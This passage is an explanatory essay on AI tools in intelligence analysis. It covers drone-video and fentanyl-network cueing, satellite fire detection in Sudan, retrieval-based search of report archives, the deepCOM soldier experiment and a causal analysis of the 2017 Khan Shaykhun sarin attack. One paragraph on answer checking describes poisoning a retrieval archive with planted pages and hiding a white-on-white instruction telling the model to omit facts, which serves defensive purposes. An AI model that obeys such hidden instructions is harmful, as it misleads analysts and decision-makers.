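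Staff can do much of this without arithmetic by agreeing in advance which observations would change their minds. CSIS proposed building such "tripwires" into monitoring software. It also suggested using public material for a first assessment of a crisis, then directing secret collection at the gaps that remain. This order makes sense on cost alone, because public material is cheaper to obtain than satellite imagery.

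### Drone video, drug networks and burned villages

Three programmes show how cueing has worked with real data, but none published enough to fill in a table like the one above.

Project Maven, the Pentagon's 2017 computer vision project, directed people's attention more than it directed sensors. BigDATAwire (2017) reported that the project's director, Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, said analysts were staring at drone video for 6 to 11 hours at a time. In Over the Horizon's *Interview with Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan* (2018), he said too much video was one of the first problems the team took on.

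The Department of Defense's memorandum *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team* (26 April 2017) gave the new team a narrow first task, which was to help process video from tactical and medium-altitude drones in the campaign against the Islamic State. The team was to start with software to detect objects, classify them and raise alerts, and to fit the software into existing programmes in 90-day sprints.

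Colonel Drew Cukor, who led Project Maven, said in the Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End* that the software would look for 38 classes of object in material that included millions of hours of video. He hoped that one analyst would eventually do two or three times as much work. He also said that AI would not be selecting targets any time soon, though the later Maven Smart System does support targeting. The software reached a battlefield within the year, after about six months of research, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*.

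These figures describe the workload and the goal, but not how often an alert was right. In video, even a low error rate can produce many false alerts. At 30 frames a second, an hour of video has 108,000 frames, so a detector that is wrong on one empty frame in a thousand would raise about 108 false alerts an hour. Engineers can reduce the number by requiring a detection to last for several frames, but the detector then misses a vehicle that appears for half a second between two buildings.

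SABLE SPEAR, a project of the US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), pointed police at people and companies in the illegal fentanyl trade. Craig Dudley, a DIA division chief, describes it in the CIA's *Studies in Intelligence* (2021). The agency asked a small Silicon Valley company to map the networks from public sources and to show its evidence to the standard of a finished report. Four months later the company had identified twice as many companies as the DIA's own analysts had, five times as many people and ten times as many illegal activities (900% more). The DIA's own news story at the time, *Defense Intelligence Agency uses artificial intelligence to confront opioid crisis* (Van Dam, 2019), gives the same 900% figure.

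Defense One's *Military Scientists Harness AI To Fight Synthetic Opioids* (2019) describes software that used one source to cue another. The software drew on 43 million websites, eight million cargo receipts, a billion satellite images and about 20 other sources. For instance, it compared an address from a website with a satellite image. If the address was a vacant field, the analysts treated that as a strong sign of deception, since an honest pharmaceutical seller wants customers to find the factory. The software also matched websites by unusual combinations of code, because web developers reuse their work. It then produced a tip for agencies such as the FBI.

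DIA analysts judged some of the flagged companies and people to be false positives, and the project used their corrections to fix the algorithm. Dudley does not say how many false positives there were, which matters. If analysts had 100 names, 95 of them correct, and software produced 500 names, 300 of them correct, the software would have roughly tripled the correct names but also raised the wrong ones from 5 to 200. That many errors might be fine if someone checks the list, but terrible if the list is used to make arrests.

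The project also produced more tips than police could act on, according to Brian Drake, who led it. The team therefore created a "criminality index", which ranked people by how many illegal acts the software had linked to them and how many kinds of crime these covered. Someone who had posted 30 advertisements for fentanyl scored higher than someone who had posted four. The ranking is simple and easy to audit, but it gives higher scores to people who are careless. A wholesaler who never advertises might score near zero, even though one look at that person could reveal more about the network than a thirtieth look at a street-level seller.

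The Humanitarian Research Lab at Yale University detects attacked villages in Sudan with satellite images and with heat sensors on NASA satellites, its director, Nathaniel Raymond, told The Record in *Tracking atrocities in Sudan*. In *Sudan's Civil War Unleashed Worst Active Genocide and Famine in the World* (Tuhus), he recalled that at the start of the war in 2023, a heat sensor called VIIRS showed fires in western communities where the Sudanese army had no troops. Those fires were unlikely to be a by-product of battle between the two armies, so they warranted a closer look.

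Raymond describes heat data and images as parts of one search and does not set out a fixed order. Sudan Witness, a separate monitoring project, follows a set sequence. According to the Centre for Information Resilience's *Sudan Witness fire map and methodology*, it starts with NASA detections, media reports or footage from residents, and then uses satellite images to verify the fire. For example, NASA data showed heat in the town of Murnei on 27 and 28 June 2023, according to the Centre's *Incident Report Murnei and Tawilah June 2023* (2024). Investigators then compared images from 26 and 28 June and found new black marks across the town centre. The Yale lab put the affected area at about 280 football fields.

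The lab has since applied the same kinds of data to a whole district. In March 2026, according to allAfrica's *Sudan*, it reported that the Rapid Support Forces, the paramilitary side in the war, had burned at least 41 farming communities near the city of El Fasher between 31 March and 12 June 2024. The lab combined heat detections with vegetation measurements and high-resolution images, and said it had high confidence in the conclusion.

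A correctly detected fire may not be the result of an attack. Also in March 2026, the lab found burn marks in a camp for displaced people in North Darfur, where fires since early February had destroyed at least 1,613 shelters. Local emergency responders blamed the latest fire on residents cooking lentils in a strong wind, Proto Thema's *Πόλεμος στο Σουδάν* reported. The heat sensor and the image both correctly showed burning, but neither could show who lit the fire. The lab needs other material to establish that, and it compares its images with online footage, social media and local news, according to *In Sudan, satellite images uncover atrocities in El-Fasher*.

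Publishing a detection can also cue an attacker. In November 2026 the lab confirmed that the Sudanese army had bombarded El Nahud, a city with many civilians. To protect them, it withheld the exact locations and the images of damage, according to allAfrica's *Yale Lab Confirms Saf Strafing En Nahud, West Kordofan* (2026).

### Gaps, decoys and silence

Cueing concentrates attention, so errors in the cues can leave large areas unwatched. Suppose an earlier crisis left the agency with thousands of labelled images of the eastern border and few of the western one. The detector works better in the east and raises more alerts there. Staff point the camera where the alerts are, analysts label the new images, and the detector improves in the east again. After a year the map shows nine launchers in the east and one in the west. Staff can expose the problem by dividing the number of launchers found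 in each area by the number of looks made there. If they made 900 looks in the east and 100 in the west, the rate is one launcher per hundred looks in both, so the difference on the map mostly reflects where the camera was pointed.

Combining sources helps only if they have different gaps. *Advancing conflict research and response through satellite-derived data* (Sticher, Bara and colleagues, 2026) compares conflict records based on news reports with records based on satellite images. News reports are thin where journalists pay little attention. Satellites collect images regardless of the news, but damage-detection software must be trained on verified examples, which come mostly from the few wars that get international attention. Isolated small buildings among trees are also harder to assess than city blocks. Both sources can therefore undercount rural violence, for unrelated reasons, and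 an analyst may mistake their agreement for confirmation.

An opponent can use decoys to cause false detections on purpose. Suppose the neighbouring army in the earlier example puts out 30 dummy launchers, and each sensor flags them as often as it flags real ones. About 22 of them will pass both checks, and precision will fall from 74% to about 35%. The staff will also waste camera time on the dummies, and all 30 may cost less than one real launcher. Analysts on SABLE SPEAR found the same tactic in their data, where some business addresses led to empty fields, and they used the false entries as evidence.

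Real launchers leave tracks and need fuel and food for their crews, so a rise in alerts without a rise in these other signs typically points to decoys. A different kind of sensor, such as a thermal one, may also help, because a wooden launcher can have the right outline but has no warm engine. Convincing false targets can also be accidental. In 2011 Raymond's earlier team mistook longhorn cattle for a mass of infantry moving through a Sudanese mountain pass towards a village, until a colleague from a satellite imagery company gave a second opinion.

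A missing detection is harder to interpret than a false alarm, because the analyst has nothing to check. The VIIRS sensor on one satellite passes at about 1:30 a.m. and 1:30 p.m., according to *Satellites capture socioeconomic disruptions during the 2022 full-scale war in Ukraine*, so a hut that burns out between passes may leave no detection. Sensors also differ in what they detect. *Exposures to combustion sources near military operations in Iraq and Afghanistan* reports that VIIRS recorded 39 fires at one rubbish-burning pit in Djibouti between 2016 and 2023, while the older MODIS sensor recorded 13. An analyst with only the MODIS data would have missed at least two thirds of the fires. Even when a sensor detects heat, the follow-up can fail. *Conflict monitoring with VIIRS Nightfire* had few images available for checking because of cloud, and each of its heat detections could lie anywhere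 in a square 750 metres across.

The absence of a detection should lower an estimate more when the sensor was more likely to detect the event. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 30% chance that attackers burned a certain village. If the sensor detects nine in ten such attacks, no detection lowers the chance to about 4%. If it detects only one in three, the chance falls to about 22%. The record for each site should therefore distinguish between places that were imaged clearly with no detection, imaged through cloud, or not imaged at all, which many maps show as the same blank space.

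A lack of reports from an area can be a warning sign. When Raymond's team started in Sudan, it plotted bombers' ranges by hand with string on a laminated map. It aimed satellites at areas that aid workers and peacekeepers could not enter, because it realised that armies were probably massing there. In October 2025, as El Fasher fell, people in contact with the lab reported 1,200 dead on a Monday morning and 10,000 that evening. By Tuesday the lab could not reach them, so a system that counted reports of violence would have wrongly shown a calm day.

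The lab's later study of El Fasher shows a better way to establish that something is missing, by looking for things that appear only in its absence. Plants grow back where people, animals and vehicles stop trampling them. In the first three months of 2026, vegetation in the city was about 9% above its pre-war average, according to allAfrica's *Yale Report Reveals El Fasher's Devastation a Year After RSF Takeover*. Eight of nine markets showed no activity in September images. The ninth showed new tents and vehicles, which indicates that the method could detect activity where there was some.

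### What random checks can reveal

The usual feedback covers only sites that the software flagged, so it cannot measure recall. To measure it, an agency has to collect on some randomly chosen sites, including ones with very low scores.

These random looks are bad at finding a few rare things but good at exposing a large failure. In the launcher example, 200 random looks at the unflagged sites have about a 4% chance of finding at least one of the two missing launchers. If the neighbour had hidden vehicles at 3% of those sites, or about 300, the same number of looks would almost certainly find at least one.

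When random looks find nothing, staff can also calculate a limit on how many sites are occupied. After *n* such looks, the true share is probably below 3 ÷ *n*, with 95% confidence. For 200 looks that is 1.5%, so nearly 150 of the 9,880 or so sites could still be occupied. Lowering the limit to 20 sites would take about 1,500 looks. Staff can use fewer if they sample more heavily where a miss is more likely or would matter more, such as cloudy valleys and roads near the border, provided they record the odds of choosing each site and correct for them.

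Random checks of confirmed alerts test for decoys and shared errors. If the staff expect a precision of 74% and check 30 confirmed sites by some better means, such as ground photographs, they should find about eight mistakes. Finding 20 would mean that something fools both sensors. In a related use of ground photographs, the Yale lab obtained pictures of bodies in the city of El Geneina in 2023 and used them to calibrate how it measures bodies in satellite images.

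This works only if the checking sensor can detect what the first one misses. Cameras that cannot see through nets will miss launchers under nets even at randomly chosen sites. An agency can test this at home by parking a few of its own vehicles under nets, photographing them from orbit and counting how many the analysts find. Raymond's warning that "new ways of seeing create new ways of being blind" was about setting the parameters of such tools incorrectly, but it applies here too.

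## Searching, translating and summarising a large body of reports

When an analyst confirms a launcher in an image, somebody writes a short report, which joins thousands of others in an archive. The answer to the minister's question about the neighbouring army may depend on six of those reports, and nobody has time to read the whole archive to find them. *Debating How the IC Should Approach Open Source Intelligence* (Pulju, 2024) summarises a 2024 round table at which a former Senate official said that one committee report on Russian election meddling drew on a million pages of public material. One person reading a page a minute would need about eight working years to finish them.

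Agencies use software to find, translate and summarise reports. Each step removes some material from what the analyst sees.

### How question-based search works

A keyword search for "leave cancelled" misses a report that officers must be back in barracks by Friday. Question-based search compares meanings instead of words. In a closed archive, which has no connection to the internet, it usually works like this:

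1. Software splits every report into passages of a few hundred words and stores the source, date and classification with each one.
2. An embedding model turns each passage into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Engineers train the model on pairs of texts that belong together, such as questions and their answers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors.
3. The analyst types a question, the same model turns it into a vector, and the program retrieves the passages with the nearest vectors, perhaps ten of them.
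4. The program gives the question and the ten passages to a large language model, with an instruction to answer only from those passages and to cite them.
5. The analyst reads the answer and opens the references.

Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. "Nearest" usually means the smallest angle between two vectors, which the program measures with the cosine:

similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

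The result is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. In an invented example with two numbers per vector, the question "Has the army cancelled leave?" is (0.9, 0.4). One report, "Officers must return to barracks by Friday", is (0.8, 0.5), and another, "The ministry cancelled its review of parental leave", is (0.2, 0.9). The similarities are 0.99 and 0.59, so the barracks report ranks first although it shares no word with the question. Keyword search would rank the parental leave report first because it contains "cancelled" and "leave".

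The reports are stored outside the language model, so staff can add one and search it minutes later without retraining the model. The program can also exclude passages that an analyst is not cleared to read. This helps with the problem, which Fortune (2024) reported, that a model may contain sensitive personal data that the officer using it has no authority to see.

Keyword search is still better for exact terms. "47th Brigade" and "74th Brigade" can have nearly the same vector, but a search for "47th" separates them. Keyword search also fails more predictably, because the analyst knows it skipped every report without the word. Running both keyword and vector searches and merging the results makes sense, especially in a large archive. Nitzl and colleagues think keyword search works for 50 texts but could quickly fail with several thousand.

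### Names and languages

Name extraction also lets analysts search the archive by name, for instance to find every report that mentions a certain general, but the labels have to be right. Three of the soldiers who tested deepCOM, the German demonstrator, had planned to use its labels to find relevant articles but gave up, for reasons such as its labelling people as places. Nitzl and colleagues expect that retraining on military reports would help, since ordinary German text seldom mentions weapons or commanders by name.

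Intercepted speech has to go through several programs in sequence. The National Security Agency (NSA), which collects American signals intelligence, described them to its staff in *Human-Language Technology in Your Future*, a newsletter that later leaked and was published by The Intercept. One program identifies the language, another transcribes the speech, and a third translates the transcript into English. For photographed pages, optical character recognition first extracts the text. An early mistake can make a call impossible to find. If the transcription program gets a village's name wrong, a search for the village may miss the call, and nothing in the English translation shows that the name is missing.

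The NSA used machine translation largely to decide which texts deserved a careful human translation, according to another issue of the newsletter in The Intercept. This is sensible, because a rough translation is often good enough for sorting. The software then covered more than 70 languages. The Cipher Brief reports that it now covers more than 90 and also identifies speakers, and that analysts use it to sort through millions of intercepted messages.

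The number of languages a tool covers is a poor guide to how well it handles each one. In a document from about 2011, published by The Intercept (2015), NSA staff wrote that a shortage of training data was making it difficult to transcribe Pashto and Farsi, at a time when American troops were fighting in Afghanistan. Models have improved greatly since then, but the languages with the least training data are often those for which an agency has the fewest linguists, so errors are more likely and harder to notice. Outsiders can't check how well the tools work now. The DoD Office of Inspector General examined them, but its report, *Evaluation of DoD Intelligence Agencies' Use of Human Language Technology* (2023), is classified.

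### The deepCOM experiment

Nitzl and colleagues ran one of the few public experiments with military users at the Bundeswehr University Munich. They randomly assigned 30 soldiers from a master's programme in intelligence and security studies to work with or without deepCOM's AI functions. They excluded one soldier for technical reasons, leaving 14 with the AI functions and 15 without.

Every soldier received the same 50 news articles and had to brief a commander on the April 2017 poison gas attack in the Syrian town of Khan Shaykhun. About a third of the articles were directly useful, a third mentioned the attack in passing, and a third were unrelated. The soldiers with the tool had question search, automatic summaries and name labels. The others used the same interface with keyword search, the first words of each paragraph in place of a summary, and no labels.

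Participants had 25 minutes to answer a set of questions in a few key points, with at least one source for each answer. In the last 5 minutes, they used NATO's five-step scale to rate how likely various statements were, and said whether their confidence in each rating was low, moderate or high. Seven experienced military analysts, whose answers became the marking key, did the same task with the control group's tools and no time limit. They took 3 hours and 49 minutes on average.

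| Kind of question | Average points with deepCOM | Average points without | Was the difference statistically clear? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short factual answers, such as "insurgents" (2 tasks) | 7.1 | 4.6 | Yes, on both tasks |
| Fuller factual answers, such as the weapons used (2 task blocks) | 5.4 | 2.8 | Borderline on both |
| Mainly argumentative answers (3 task blocks) | 5.7 | 4.1 | No, on none of them |
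| All questions | 18.2 | 11.5 | Yes |

If the tool had no effect, chance would produce a total difference this large in only about 7 in 1,000 experiments. Nitzl and colleagues conclude that the tool helps mainly with direct factual questions and helps less as questions become more complex and ambiguous.

The evidence for the second half of that conclusion is weaker. The soldiers with the tool averaged more points on the argumentative questions, but individual scores varied so much that chance could explain the difference. On one of those tasks, they averaged 1.7 points, compared with 1.0 for the soldiers without it. A rough calculation from the published averages and spreads puts the tool's effect on that task between a loss of half a point and a gain of almost two. Two of the three argumentative blocks also came near the end, when both groups were running out of time.

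The tool also brought the soldiers' probability ratings closer to the experts'. The average distance was 0.85 with the tool and 1.04 without it, a difference that was only just statistically significant. For example, almost all the experts thought it "highly unlikely" that the gas was something other than sarin, chlorine or a mixture of them. Most soldiers with the tool agreed, while those without it chose "unlikely" on average. The tool did not change the soldiers' confidence, and both groups were less confident than the experts. Nitzl and colleagues suspect that the soldiers knew they had not had time to read everything. If so, their caution was fairly healthy, since a tool that raised confidence faster than accuracy would be worse.

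Because the study had only 29 participants, the size of the benefit is very uncertain. The published figures are consistent with a true gain of about 2 to 12 points. The participants were students, not experienced analysts, and their average age was 27. Nitzl and colleagues assume that experienced analysts would see even more value in the tool, but they might see less, because someone who already knows where to look has less need of a search tool.

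The design may also have favoured the tool. All 50 articles contained the words "Syria" and "poison gas", so the most obvious keyword search returned everything. That can happen in a real archive too, but it means the experiment compared question search with keyword search in a situation where keywords work poorly. Because the soldiers used all three functions together, the scores cannot show which one helped. The soldiers rated the summaries highest, at 4.2 out of 5, and the name labels lowest, at 3.1.

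Experts' answers are a reasonable standard for dates and weapons. For a disputed event, however, a high score means agreement with seven German analysts, who could share a mistake, and soldiers could get no credit for correct points the analysts had missed. Nitzl and colleagues also do not report whether the markers knew which group an answer came from. They compare the experts' 3 hours and 49 minutes with the soldiers' 30 minutes and take the difference as a sign that AI can save time. The comparison shows very little, because the soldiers without the tool also took 30 minutes, when the timer stopped them.

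One of the four researchers works for Aleph Alpha, a German AI company. The article describes deepCOM as proprietary without naming its owner, and declares no commercial or financial relationships that could create a conflict of interest. This doesn't make the scores wrong, but a replication by people with no link to an AI supplier would be especially useful.

### OSIRIS and the NSA's plans

OSIRIS, the CIA's platform for open-source material, is the best-known system in daily use. According to Pulju's article in the CIA's own journal, it became operational in 2023 and is available to the other American intelligence agencies. Fortune reported that thousands of analysts were using it by May 2024. It runs on several commercial models and produces annotated summaries. Before its release, Popular Science's *The CIA is building its version of ChatGPT* described a chatbot that would give citations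 with its summaries.

Ewbank (2024), who ran digital innovation at the CIA until early 2024, writes in *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the U.S. Intelligence Community* that OSIRIS does not produce analytic products. However, she recommends the chatbot for questioning assumptions and exploring alternative scenarios, which go well beyond finding and shortening reports. None of these accounts gives an error rate. Nand Mulchandani, then the CIA's chief technology officer, told Fortune that OSIRIS was the only large language model in wide use that the agency had disclosed, so the public record may contain little about how the agency searches its secret archives.

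An agency that wants to search secret material has to decide where the model runs. A commercial cloud service is quick to set up, but every question passes through another company's computers (Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026, *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations*). Running an open model on the agency's own machines avoids this. The questions can be sensitive even when the archive is public. In November 2026 the CIA and ODNI discovered a breach of an unclassified system for analysing open-source material. Officials have not named the system. A cybersecurity adviser cited in *Unclassified intel system hit by hackers, affecting CIA, ODNI* (Starks, 2026) said that anyone who can see what analysts search for learns about American priorities and blind spots. Such systems are hard to secure because they need an internet connection.

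The NSA's cybersecurity chief also expects AI to do tasks that now take days or weeks "much faster", according to *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The agency's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said that a human will always have to "double-, triple-check" the models' output and confirm that its use is lawful, ExecutiveGov reported. If software does a week's reading in an hour, analysts will spend most of the remaining time on those checks, so they need to know which errors to look for.

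### How answers go wrong, and how to check them

The search may fail to retrieve a relevant report. Part of the cause is the cut-off: if 25 passages bear on the question and the program passes on ten, the model answers as though the other 15 did not exist. Analysts can test for this by asking about reports they already know and counting how many come back. They can also estimate how many relevant reports exist by comparing two different searches:

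estimated total = (found by first search × found by second search) ÷ found by both

Suppose question search finds 40 relevant reports, keyword search finds 30, and 24 appear in both lists. Multiplying 40 by 30 and dividing by 24 gives an estimated total of 50 relevant reports. The two searches together found 46, so about four are still missing. The formula assumes that a report missed by one search is no more likely than any other to be missed by the second. But both searches will probably miss a badly transcribed call, so the analyst should treat four as a minimum.

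A summary can lose a caveat even when every word in it comes from the original. For example, "The ministry denied that fuel was moving to the border" can shrink to "Fuel was moving to the border". deepCOM mostly shortens text by leaving words out, which helps to keep invented material out of a summary but doesn't stop it from dropping an essential word. Software can list the negations, hedges such as "reportedly", and source descriptions in each original, then flag any summary that lacks them. The analyst should read the original paragraph behind any sentence that will support a judgment.

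Search results can also make one source look like several. If five news sites reprint the same agency story, the program may retrieve all five and list them as five references. Suppose the analyst starts with a 20% chance that a claim is true, and that one such story is three times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. One story raises the chance to 43%. Five independent stories would raise it to 98%, but five copies of one story leave it at 43%. Nitzl and colleagues note that reports of the same event from several places add credibility, but this holds only if those places learned of it separately. Analysts can check by tracing each report to the original source of its information and counting the distinct sources. Software can help by grouping passages with nearly identical vectors, which can catch copies in different languages that a reader might not recognise.

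AI tools can also invent content. Palmieri and colleagues reviewed 74 studies, of which more than 20 named this as a concern, but only one had measured it from start to finish in an open-source intelligence system. That system used retrieval and had a rate of 4%, under favourable conditions that others cannot reproduce. Even at that rate, an analyst who gets 50 answers a day would see about two with invented material.

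A tool is especially likely to invent an answer when the archive does not contain one. The deepCOM experiment included two trick questions. One was which other nations took part in the American air strike that followed the gas attack, when in fact none did. The tool got both questions wrong because it always found some passage that seemed to fit. An analyst who asks such a tool "What evidence is there that this is an exercise?" may get evidence even if none exists. Current models can be much better at replying that the reports contain no answer, but an agency should confirm this by including unanswerable questions in its tests.

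The basic way to check an individual answer is to open each reference and see whether the passage supports the sentence, because a model can cite a real document for a claim that isn't in it. Nitzl and colleagues also mention a statistical method, in which a program runs the same question through the model several times and measures how much the answers differ in meaning. If ten runs give six different dates, the model is probably guessing. Ten identical answers are less informative, because a model can repeat the same mistake every time.

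That method does not protect against planted text, because the model will accurately repeat what the false document says. Retrieval makes planting easier than it looks. If the program passes ten passages to the model, an opponent can supply the whole answer by planting only about ten pages among a million, written to match the questions analysts are likely to ask. A list of the analysts' past searches would make those pages easier to write. The opponent can also hide an instruction in a page, for instance in white letters on a white background, telling the model to leave out any mention of the railway yards. Palmieri and colleagues found that researchers had tested AI agents for open-source work only without an opponent, so the published results are a poor guide to performance against one.

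Detecting machine-written text helps a little, but honest people also write with AI, and people can lie without it. NSA (2025) calls the distinction between human and AI authorship critical in intelligence analysis, and its technical journal describes a detector. A better check is to record where each document came from and when it entered the archive, then ask the question again without the newest or least known sources. If the answer changes from "exercise" to "unclear" when three websites added last month are excluded, the analyst should find out who runs them before briefing the minister.

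## Building and testing a causal account of events

An analyst with reliable reports can tell the minister which of the neighbour's units moved and when. The minister will also ask why they moved, because the right response depends on the reason. If the neighbour wants concessions in the trade talks, offering one might persuade it to withdraw its tanks, but a concession would achieve nothing if the tanks are there for an annual exercise.

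### What a pattern leaves out

Software is good at finding patterns in past events, but different causes can produce the same pattern. Suppose that over 120 months, a neighbour's army moved towards the border in 8 of the 10 months with trade talks and in only 2 of the other 110. This looks like strong evidence that the talks trigger the movements, but an annual exercise in March would explain all of them if the army moved every March and in no other month. In that case, eight rounds of talks happened to fall in March, the army also moved in the two Marches without talks, and it did not move during the two rounds held in other months.

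A forecaster could still use the talks to predict movements, at least while the schedule of talks stays the same. But the pattern doesn't help in deciding whether to offer a concession. That decision depends on what would happen if the talks went differently, and the analyst needs a causal account to work that out.

Even when two events are clearly connected, it may be unclear which caused which. *Human-machine collaboration in intelligence analysis* (Toniolo, Cerutti and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a fictional city, Kish, where people fall ill and a water-pumping station explodes. Bacteria in the water may have reacted with chlorine and released an explosive gas. Or someone may have planted a bomb containing toxic chemicals, which destroyed the station and poisoned the water. Software that only links "illness" to "explosion" can't distinguish between these explanations.

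### The gas attack on Khan Shaykhun

On 4 April 2017, the nerve agent sarin killed around 100 people in the Syrian town of Khan Shaykhun, according to UN News' *Both ISIL and Syrian Government responsible for use of chemical weapons* (2017). The soldiers who tested deepCOM had to brief a commander on this attack. A fact-finding mission from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW, 2017) concluded that the victims had been poisoned by sarin or a similar substance, most likely released from a crater in a road. The mission had no mandate to decide who was responsible.

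The OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism took on that question, and its *Seventh report* (2017) sets out the evidence in enough detail for readers to follow the reasoning and disagree with it.

The first step is to date the events, since a cause can't come after its effect. Satellite images from 3 April showed no crater. Forensic analysts dated two witnesses' videos of smoke plumes to between 6:42 and 6:52 the next morning. The inspectors combined this evidence with witness statements and early news reports to place the release of sarin between 6:30 and 7:00.

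The next step is to list rival explanations. The inspectors started with eight scenarios, including some that governments had proposed, and by the end most of the information supported three:

- An aircraft dropped a bomb filled with sarin.
- Someone set off a container of sarin on the road, to make the Syrian government look guilty.
- A Syrian air strike hit a building where an armed group kept toxic chemicals. In one version this was a weapons depot on the eastern edge of town, and in another it was a house.

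An analyst then asks what each explanation predicts. A bomb filled with liquid needs little explosive, so it should leave the mark of a heavy impact but little blast damage. An explosion on the road should damage whatever is nearby. If a strike on a depot released the sarin, nobody should fall ill before the strike, and the depot should contain traces of sarin.

These predictions show which evidence to look for. Diagnostic evidence is much more likely under one explanation than under the others. All three explanations could involve sarin, so the victims' symptoms were not diagnostic. The table compares the explanations with some of the inspectors' findings.

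| Finding | Air-dropped sarin bomb | Struck depot or house | Staged explosion on the road | How software could help, and how it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People fell ill between 6:30 and 7:00, and the government dated its air strike to about noon | Fits, if the government's time is wrong | Conflicts, for the depot | Fits | It could sort videos by time, but mistake posting times for filming times |
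| The crater contained sarin, and later samples from the house did not | Fits | Conflicts | Fits | It could map the samples, but treat "not found" as "never there" |
| A metal cabinet 3 to 5 metres from the crater had no significant holes | Fits | Not relevant | Conflicts | It could measure the crater from photographs, but miss signs that someone had disturbed the site |
| The sarin contained marker chemicals that match Syria's stockpile | Fits | Possible, if the group had obtained government stock | Possible, for the same reason | It could compare laboratory results, but turn "Syrian ingredient" into "Syrian attack" |
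| Symptoms matched sarin poisoning | Fits | Fits | Fits | It could extract symptoms from records, but count each patient as a separate reason |
| 57 of 247 medical records showed admissions before the attack | Awkward | Awkward | Fits somewhat better | It could find the odd times, but leave them out of a summary |
| Air force logs showed no strike on the town | Awkward | Awkward | Fits | It could compare logs with public statements, but accept a false entry as fact |

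The depot explanation is the easiest to reject. People fell ill about five hours before the strike that supposedly released the gas. The building also seems to have been a medical site, where rescuers treated victims earlier that morning.

The house passes the timing test because one of the plumes in the morning videos rose from it. Witnesses had heard that an armed group stored ammunition and barrels there. But samples the Syrian government later took from the house showed no trace of sarin. This result is more credible than much of the government's other evidence because the government would have benefited from finding sarin there.

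An analyst tests a causal account by asking what would have happened without each suspected cause. People would still have fallen ill at dawn without the noon strike, and there would still be sarin in the crater without the bomb on the house. But if the analyst rules out whatever made the crater, no known release of sarin remains.

### The strongest rival and the remaining doubts

A staged explosion would explain the timing, the crater and the sarin. The Syrian government suggested that someone had placed a 25-litre container of sarin on the road with no more than 10 kg of explosive. The inspectors' experts thought that such a blast would have done much more damage, and that a large metal fragment was buried too deep in the crater for this explanation to be likely. The Joint Investigative Mechanism still could not completely rule out a device on the ground.

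The government also argued that sarin found at the site ten days later was evidence of a badly calculated ground explosion. The inspectors answered that a bomb would leave more sarin on the ground than the container would. They assumed a bomb would release 150 to 250 litres and leave 10% to 15% of it, or 15 to about 37 litres, on the ground. At the low end, their answer holds only if the container left less than 60% of its sarin on the road, so it is weaker evidence than the crater.

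The medical records deserved more attention because they are among the few findings that favour the strongest rival explanation. The inspectors did not investigate the early admission times and could not tell whether staging or poor record-keeping in a crisis explained them.

Contrary evidence should lower an estimate in proportion to how diagnostic it is. If the other evidence makes a bomb ten times as likely as staging, and these are the only two explanations, the probability of a bomb is 91%. If early admission times are twice as likely after a staged attack as after a real one, they lower the odds of a bomb to 5 to 1, or 83%. An analyst whose summary leaves out those times would stay at 91%.

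Even with the crater explained, investigators still have to identify who dropped the bomb. France and the United States published information that put a Syrian Su-22 jet over the town at 6:37 and 6:46. Another flight map showed an aircraft coming no closer to the town than about 5 kilometres. A Syrian pilot told inspectors he had flown within 7 to 9 kilometres of it to attack a different place with conventional bombs. A weapons expert thought a bomb could reach the town from those distances, depending on the aircraft's height, speed and path.

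The inspectors found nothing that specifically confirmed or excluded an attack by a Su-22 from the airbase in question. Their leadership panel was nevertheless "confident" that the Syrian government was responsible. It based this on the combination of the signs of an aerial bomb, the Syrian aircraft nearby and the match between the sarin and Syria's stockpile. The match is strong evidence of where an ingredient of the sarin came from, but not of who released it. However, anyone who accepts that a bomb was dropped but rejects Syrian responsibility has to suggest another aircraft.

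The inspectors also never visited the town, because of the danger and because someone had filled the crater with concrete. Russia used its veto three times in one month during Security Council discussions of Syria, and the Council did not renew the inspectors' mandate. In the Russian International Affairs Council's *The End of OPCW-UN mechanism. What Stands Behind the Russian "No"?*, a former UN inspector attributes the vetoes to concern about the quality of the investigation.

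The last step is to state what would change the conclusion. Staging would be much more likely if phone or ambulance records showed patients in hospital before 6:30, or if 10 kg of explosive left a nearby metal cabinet undamaged in a field test. A complete radar record with no aircraft in range would practically rule out the bomb. It's best to write this list before the evidence arrives, because people easily explain away awkward findings afterwards.

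### Counting the same evidence twice

Counting reprints of one news story as separate reports can make a claim look better supported than it is, and the same mistake can distort a causal account. A new report multiplies the odds that an account is correct, just as a sensor's alert does, so counting a reprint as a new report changes those odds without any new evidence.

Suppose an analyst starts with even odds between two explanations and receives a report that is four times more likely under the first. The odds become 4 to 1 in favor of the first explanation, a probability of 80%. A second report then makes the same claim. If the analyst treats it as independent and equally strong evidence, the odds become 16 to 1, or 94%. But if the second report only copies the first, the probability should stay at 80%, because the copy would exist whichever explanation was true.

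Many reports are partly copied. A journalist might rewrite someone else's story but also call one new witness. If the new material is 1.5 times more likely under the first explanation than under the alternative, the odds rise from 4-to-1 to 6-to-1, a probability of about 86%.

The Joint Investigative Mechanism looked for circular reporting, in which sources repeat one another, so that it could rely on independent sources for corroboration. But evidence can be double counted even when no source copies another. Three of the eight findings behind the Mechanism's judgment depend partly on how many people the sarin affected, so the same victims would count three times in a matrix with a separate row for each finding.

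Relying on a single source can have serious consequences. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for American intelligence agencies, describes one case in *Using REASON to Improve Intel Analysis* (2023). Virtually all American intelligence on Iraq's alleged mobile biological weapons facilities came from one informant, codenamed Curveball, who had made it up.

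Language models make it easy to duplicate evidence. If someone archives a model's summary of an intercepted call, another model may later retrieve both the call and the summary and cite them as two sources for one conversation. An analyst can make a similar mistake by showing a model a theory and then treating the model's agreement as a second opinion.

### Analysis of Competing Hypotheses

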